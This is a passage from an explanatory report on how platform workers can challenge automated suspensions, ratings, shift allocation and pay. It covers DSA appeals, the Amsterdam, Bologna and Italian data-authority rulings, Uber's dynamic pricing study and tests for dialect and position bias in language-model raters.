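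The DSA already forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, as the European Parliament's written question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), points out. A ban like this doesn't guarantee a good review. The consultancy KPMG compared DSA audits and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, including internal complaint handling.

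A sensible compromise is to let a model grant an appeal but never refuse one. Suppose 600 couriers appeal, 150 of them innocent, and the model reopens the accounts of 100 innocent couriers and, by mistake, 20 others. People then review the remaining 480 appeals, which takes 360 hours instead of 450. The platform saves less than one reviewer's time, but 100 innocent couriers avoid a two-week wait and keep €84,000 between them. If the model could also refuse appeals, the 50 innocent couriers it missed would lose without a person reading their case.

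Under this arrangement, dishonest couriers will look for wording that persuades the model. The platform can limit this by requiring a document it can check, such as a message in its own chat system, and by having people audit a random sample of the accounts the model reopens. Accusations of violence should go straight to a person.

### Figures a platform should publish

Reports under the DSA must state the error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* adds that a standard template records how many complaints platforms received and whether they upheld or reversed the decision. A work platform should publish more than that, at least twice a year. The last column uses figures from the invented month, with others invented where needed.

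| Figure | Invented month |
|---|---|
| Suspensions and deactivations, by rule | 5,000 |
| Software recommendations that people rejected beforehand, and share of planted errors they caught | 250 and 50% |
| Appeals, and share of suspended workers who appealed | 600 and 12% |
| Reversal rate, leaving out cases that the worker fixed with a new document | 25% |
| Error rate among unchallenged suspensions, with sample size and margin | 8% of 400, ± 2.7 points |
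| Median time to a decision, and the time within which 90% of workers had one | 6 days and 13 days |
| Accounts reopened after a search for similar mistakes | 84 |
| Earnings lost by workers whose appeals succeeded, and compensation paid | €126,000 and €126,000 |
| Disputes taken to an outside body, share lost, and share of rulings carried out | 40, 50% and 100% |
| Model versions used, with the date of each change | A until 31 May, B from 1 June |

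Platforms have to use the same definitions, or their numbers will mislead. The reversal rates Maynard reports range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, but services don't count complaints in the same way. After two years of such reports, the Commission and the platforms were still discussing inconsistencies in the data on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

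The error rate among unchallenged suspensions is the easiest figure to manipulate, because the platform reviews its own decisions. A regulator could draw the 400 cases itself and have independent reviewers review 50 of them again. If the platform found 4 of those 50 suspensions wrong and the independent reviewers found 15, the published 8% would be unreliable.

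## Challenging ratings, work allocation and pay

Couriers know when they have been suspended, but they may never find out that they are getting slightly worse jobs than a colleague. Software makes thousands of small decisions a year about each worker's ratings, job offers and fares. It doesn't notify workers of these decisions, and the app doesn't show them what it offered anyone else.

Suppose the invented courier earns €4 a delivery and makes 15 deliveries a day. If the software starts paying 20 cents less for each one, the courier loses €21 a week, or more than €1,000 a year. The courier may not notice, because no single payment looks wrong. Even if the courier does notice the fall in income, it could have other causes: demand may have dropped, the platform may have recruited more couriers, or the software may have moved this courier down the queue. Telling these causes apart requires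 other couriers' records, so most challenges to ratings, allocation and pay have come from unions, groups of workers and regulators.

The court cases and pay studies concern older software. The experiments on biased scoring test language models, but not on platform workers' actual ratings.

### Who workers think is deciding

For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services, and 21 other people with a stake in the sector. Software allocated jobs and managed performance, but the workers believed that human teams ultimately controlled the rules. Most didn't know the term "AI". The workers couldn't tell why the app allocated jobs as it did, for instance when it seemed to favour people who worked longer hours or had just joined.

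The workers are partly right, because people at the company set the software's goals and decide how much it pays. But a worker who thinks a dispatcher is withholding orders will complain to support staff, who may be unable to see or change the ranking. Chat support was the most-used feature in the study, but it handled penalties and payouts poorly, and workers wanted to reach a person within a fixed time. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs are among millions of workers.

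Not knowing who or what decides can also change how people work. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 15 UK drivers. One explained that a driver who turns down two trips and then gets no offers starts to wonder, "Is the system trying to ignore me?", and accepts the next trip whether it suits them or not. Drivers who can't find out whether the software penalises refusals will behave as if it does, even if it doesn't.

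### The Amsterdam judgments on matching, pricing and ratings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided two cases about everyday management on 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on Uber's deactivations. In one, UK drivers asked Uber to explain their average ratings, the "batched matching" system that pairs drivers with passengers, and the upfront pricing that sets the fare before the trip. In the other, UK drivers asked Ola about trip allocation, an "earning profile" and a fraud probability score. Metikoš notes that the drivers relied on their GDPR right to learn the logic of automated decisions.

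The drivers mostly won. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the decisions that met the legal test for automated decision-making included assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers. This matters because a company can argue that any single fare or job offer hardly affects the driver. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set pay and prices. According to WageIndicator, the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision. Uber had one month to comply or face a penalty.

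Both companies also had to supply data in a format that a computer can process. PDF files weren't enough, according to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola judgment. If a PDF lists 3,000 trips, a driver can't easily add them up or combine them with a colleague's.

The District Court had given the drivers much less in 2021. It found their requests for all their data too general. WageIndicator reports that Uber had to disclose ratings data without identifying passengers, but the court refused the request about upfront pricing. Ola had to disclose anonymised ratings and the information behind the earning profile and fraud score, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Ola didn't have to change the format of its files.

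The District Court also found in 2021 that Ola had used an entirely automated system to make deductions from one driver's earnings, as UK Human Rights Blog reports. WageIndicator's summary of the 2023 appeal doesn't mention deductions. A deduction is the easiest pay decision to contest because, unlike a low fare or a trip given to another driver, it leaves an entry with a date and an amount, and the driver can ask what it was for.

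These were requests for information, so the court didn't raise anyone's fares or correct a rating. Anonymity also limits what drivers can do with ratings. A driver who sees five one-star ratings without the trips they belong to can check the average, but can't explain that a road closure delayed one of those passengers.

### Shift rankings at Deliveroo and Foodinho

Workers can sometimes show that a ranking is unlawful without knowing exactly how it works. Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book shifts in advance, and the company ranked riders by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times. The highest-ranked riders could book the next week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, others from 3 p.m., and the rest from 5 p.m., when fewer shifts were left. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift, or didn't log in for it, was rated less reliable.

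Unions in the CGIL confederation sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Tribunal of Bologna ruled that the ranking was indirectly discriminatory because it treated all such absences alike. A rider who was ill, on strike or looking after a child lost the same standing as one who didn't feel like working. The tribunal noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for some injuries at work and for faults in the app, so the software could distinguish between reasons when the company wanted it to.

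Deliveroo, which had already dropped the system, objected that nobody had presented an actual case of discrimination. But Italian law lets unions challenge a practice that harms a group even when they can't identify individual victims, and the tribunal awarded the unions €50,000. Group claims like this suit disputes over work allocation well, because a rider who never saw the best shifts would struggle to prove which ones they would have got.

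A platform could fix a ranking that penalises riders for protected absences by letting them mark an absence as protected without giving the software a reason. The platform would then leave that absence out of the ranking and have a person check a sample of the marked absences. This would be safer than having a language model read riders' explanations, because the model would then process information about health and strikes.

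Italy's data protection authority examined a similar system at Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company. Foodinho gave riders an "excellence" score, based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and riders with high scores could book shifts first. In 2021 the authority fined the company €2.6 million. It found that Foodinho hadn't properly informed riders about the system, hadn't ensured that its results were accurate and fair, and had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. It also ordered the company to take measures against discriminatory use of the feedback.

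In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million. It had investigated the company after a rider died in a road accident and an automated message deactivated his account. It again found that riders lacked safeguards against automated decisions, including those that scored them and assigned orders. The first fine evidently did not correct the problem, so an authority that orders changes to a ranking should also check later whether the company has made them.

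### Rebuilding pay from drivers' own records

Until 2023 Uber took a fixed share of each UK fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber's chief executive described the aim to investors as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

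Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford got round this with data access requests. Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit behind several of the Amsterdam cases, collected the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each response contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times. They calculated hourly pay with and without the time drivers spend waiting for a job. An employment tribunal had counted this as working time, but Uber doesn't pay for it.

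| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Amount Uber kept per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before with the year after. Drivers still pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of them. Hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time is counted but by only 3% when it is not, so drivers lost mainly because they waited longer for each trip. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024, and leaves out Uber's own costs, such as staff.

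Uber can keep more money without raising its average share per trip, because it takes a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 passengers paid, which is 34%. At a fixed 25%, it would have kept £12.50.

This helps explain how Uber and its drivers can both be right. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's earlier response to reports of shares as high as 47%. The company said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports this, although Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Uber also calculates its share differently, first subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees. Around the end of 2024 it began showing drivers a weekly average, which would still hide a pattern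 like the one in the example.

Of the 114 drivers with records throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference between these groups in experience or hours, though drivers who kept or raised their pay tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

Pay also became harder to predict from experience. The researchers trained a model on each year's trips, tested it on the next year's, and scored it with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Drivers' old knowledge of which trips paid well had become useless, but they could in principle learn the new pattern.

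The 258 drivers were volunteers from about 100,000 in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to volunteer. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the study can't show how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay. Its evidence on how fares were split between Uber and drivers is stronger, because the split comes directly from Uber's pricing. However, that evidence has a one-year gap because Uber's files didn't contain usable passenger fares between February 2022 and February 2023.

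Workers in the US have built similar tools. Binns and colleagues cite one for the delivery platform Shipt, where a new pay algorithm also raised some workers' pay and cut others'. Another, FairFare, estimates the share of fares that ride-hailing companies take. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

### The collective claim over dynamic pay

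On 2 September 2026 a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The court has published an extract, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The claim covers everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK.

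The foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR by setting pay and allocating trips without human involvement. It also says that Uber had no lawful basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data and sent data to the US without proper safeguards for more than two years. It wants Uber to stop fully automating pay and trip allocation, stop training its algorithms on drivers' data, destroy the data concerned and compensate drivers.

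Working for the foundation, the economic consultancy Oxera made a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses from trip data obtained through access requests. It found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK, 66.7% earned less, losing an average of £5,337. These averages cover only the drivers who lost money. If the other third of UK drivers had broken even, the average loss across all UK drivers in the data would be about £3,560, and any gains would lower it further.

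Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, though it hadn't yet seen the claim when it responded, according to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026). The company says that drivers see a trip's destination and their pay before accepting it and can refuse, that most of the fare goes to them, and that its own share has remained stable.

Uber's best argument is that a driver who dislikes one fare can refuse it and wait for another. This is less convincing for allocation, because drivers can't accept trips the app never offers them. It also doesn't work against a claim about a whole year's pay if the other fares come from the same software. The 2023 judgment on matching and pricing helps the drivers, but it only concerned their right to information.

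The two sides may also dispute what pay to use as the baseline. *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Worker Info Exchange International's page recruiting drivers for the claim, says Uber made its UK commission variable in 2022. Binns and colleagues date dynamic pricing to February 2023. Uber's files lack usable passenger fares for most of the period between those dates, so drivers' screenshots from those months could be valuable.

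If the drivers win, a practical remedy would be for Uber to publish its fare formula and have a person review a month of a driver's fares when the driver objects. Uber could hardly have a person approve every fare, because the app sets each one within seconds.

### When a language model gives the rating

A language model could rate a courier by reading their chats with customers, or grade a data labeller's written answers. The courier couldn't recalculate that score the way they could a star average. The score may also depend on things that have nothing to do with the work.

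Dialect can affect how a language model judges a person. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared seven German dialects with standard German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits, and the bias also appeared in the models' decisions. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias even more than showing them text written in it.

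The order in which a model sees two workers can affect which one it favours. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and found that many favoured an answer because of its position, especially when the two were about equally good. Couriers competing for the last early booking slot would often be that closely matched. Length can mislead a model too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) padded answers with reworded repetitions. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Those models are old, and the gap between them suggests that newer ones may resist padding better. Priest's 2026 experiment with rewritten complaints showed that sensitivity to style has lasted longer.

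A platform can test for such a bias by changing one feature of a message and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a model scores couriers' messages to customers from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The tester takes eight real messages in standard English and has a fluent speaker rewrite each in a dialect without changing its meaning. The model scores every version 20 times. The table shows the average scores, which are invented for illustration.

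| Message about | Standard English | Dialect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late order | 82 | 78 | −4 |
| A locked gate | 75 | 74 | −1 |
| A missing drink | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| A wrong address | 68 | 69 | +1 |
| Spilled soup | 77 | 72 | −5 |
| A broken lift | 85 | 82 | −3 |
| A refused payment | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| No answer at the door | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| **Average** | **78.5** | **75.5** | **−3.0** |

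The differences have a standard deviation of 2.45, so the 95% margin of error is:

2.36 × 2.45 ÷ √8 ≈ 2.0 points

The dialect therefore lowers the score by between about 1 and 5 points. If the same 16 scores had come from 16 unrelated messages, the margin would have been about 7 points and the tester couldn't have ruled out chance. Pairing narrows the margin because it removes the differences between a message about a missing drink and one about a wrong address.

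If couriers need an average of 76 to book shifts early, the three-point gap means that only the standard-English versions qualify. A courier who writes in the dialect would lose the best shifts every week without ever receiving a decision they could appeal.

The tester should also rewrite the eight messages in different standard English. If those scores fall by 3 points too, the model is reacting to the rewriting and not to the dialect. In separate tests, the tester can add a polite sentence that contains no information, or move the message from the start of the file to the end. When the model compares two couriers directly, the platform should run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

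An instruction to "ignore dialect" may not solve the problem, so the platform has to repeat the test after adding it. If the gap remains, the platform should stop using the score to allocate work. It should also recalculate the rankings of everyone the score affected, because the test measures an average effect and can't identify which couriers lost a shift because of it.

### Building a case together

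Couriers can't run such tests themselves because the platform controls the model, but they can start by requesting the records they have a right to see. UK Human Rights Blog reports that drivers in the Ola case said openly that they needed data to "organise themselves and build collective bargaining power". In the parallel Uber case, the District Court held that drivers don't have to give special reasons for a request, and that wanting to check whether their data was correct and lawfully used was enough.

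A group that pools records should ask for the same fields over the same period, in a format that software can read. To check pay, it needs the time, distance, waiting time, customer's price and worker's pay for each job. To check allocation, it also needs the offers workers refused and the times they were online without an offer. Trip records also reveal where people live and when they are away, so the records need protection. Worker Info Exchange processed the raw files on a dedicated laptop in its office, and the Oxford researchers received copies with names removed and each driver's ID replaced by a code.

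Pooled records show what happened to workers' pay but often not why, so someone also has to examine the software. Under Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive, employees' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice when a platform introduces or substantially changes automated management. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's proportionate costs. The expert could ask the platform to run the dialect test and watch. In countries that haven't transposed the directive, unions would have to negotiate for these rights.

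A representative action can combine many small losses into a claim worth bringing. A courier who loses €1,000 a year won't hire an economist, but 5,000 couriers with the same loss are together losing €5 million a year. In the Netherlands, residents normally belong to a collective claim unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. A driver in Manchester may therefore have to opt in to the Uber claim.

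### How organisations respond and which challenges succeed

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. The cases they discuss in detail come from areas such as welfare, schools, policing and hiring, so they apply to ride-hailing and delivery by analogy. They identify six ways organisations resist challenges. The last column of the table lists how platform workers could prepare for each.

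| Response | Example | What workers can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday said it only supplied hiring software and employers made the decisions | A list of who built, bought and runs the system |
| Playing down the harm | Arkansas pointed to people who got more home care, while nearly half had large cuts | Pooled records of how many workers lost and how much |
| Restricting complaints | Clearview AI said an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company | A claim in a court with power over the company |
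| Praising the algorithm | Boris Johnson called the UK's exam-grading system "robust" | Arguments about fair procedure as well as accuracy |
| Keeping it secret | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret | Data requests and an expert bound by confidentiality |
| Making small or slow concessions | Arkansas adjusted individual cases but resisted a wider audit | Deadlines, and checks after a settlement |

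The quickest successes combined several advantages. In 2020, UK students forced the government to withdraw the exam-grading algorithm within days of receiving their results. Each student had a grade to contest, everyone knew who was responsible, and teachers' assessments could replace the algorithm's grades. Publicity alone achieved less. Google employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government were well organised and visible, but the contract prevented the company from withdrawing.

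By these standards, a deduction or an unfair shift ranking is a promising target because the harm is specific and the platform can change the rule cheaply. Dynamic pay is harder to challenge. Uber used a fixed commission for years, so an alternative exists, but the company would lose a source of income by returning to it. Workers therefore need a court or regulator that can force the change.

The Idaho case shows why workers should argue about procedure too. When the state refused to reveal its formula, people who had lost care argued they had never had a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement for the formula in 2017, but Idaho still hadn't fully implemented it in 2026. Workers who settle a pay claim would benefit from asking for regular trip-level data as part of the settlement, so they can check whether the platform has really changed how it pays them. Pi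 and colleagues chose publicised disputes, so their cases can't show how often challenges succeed.
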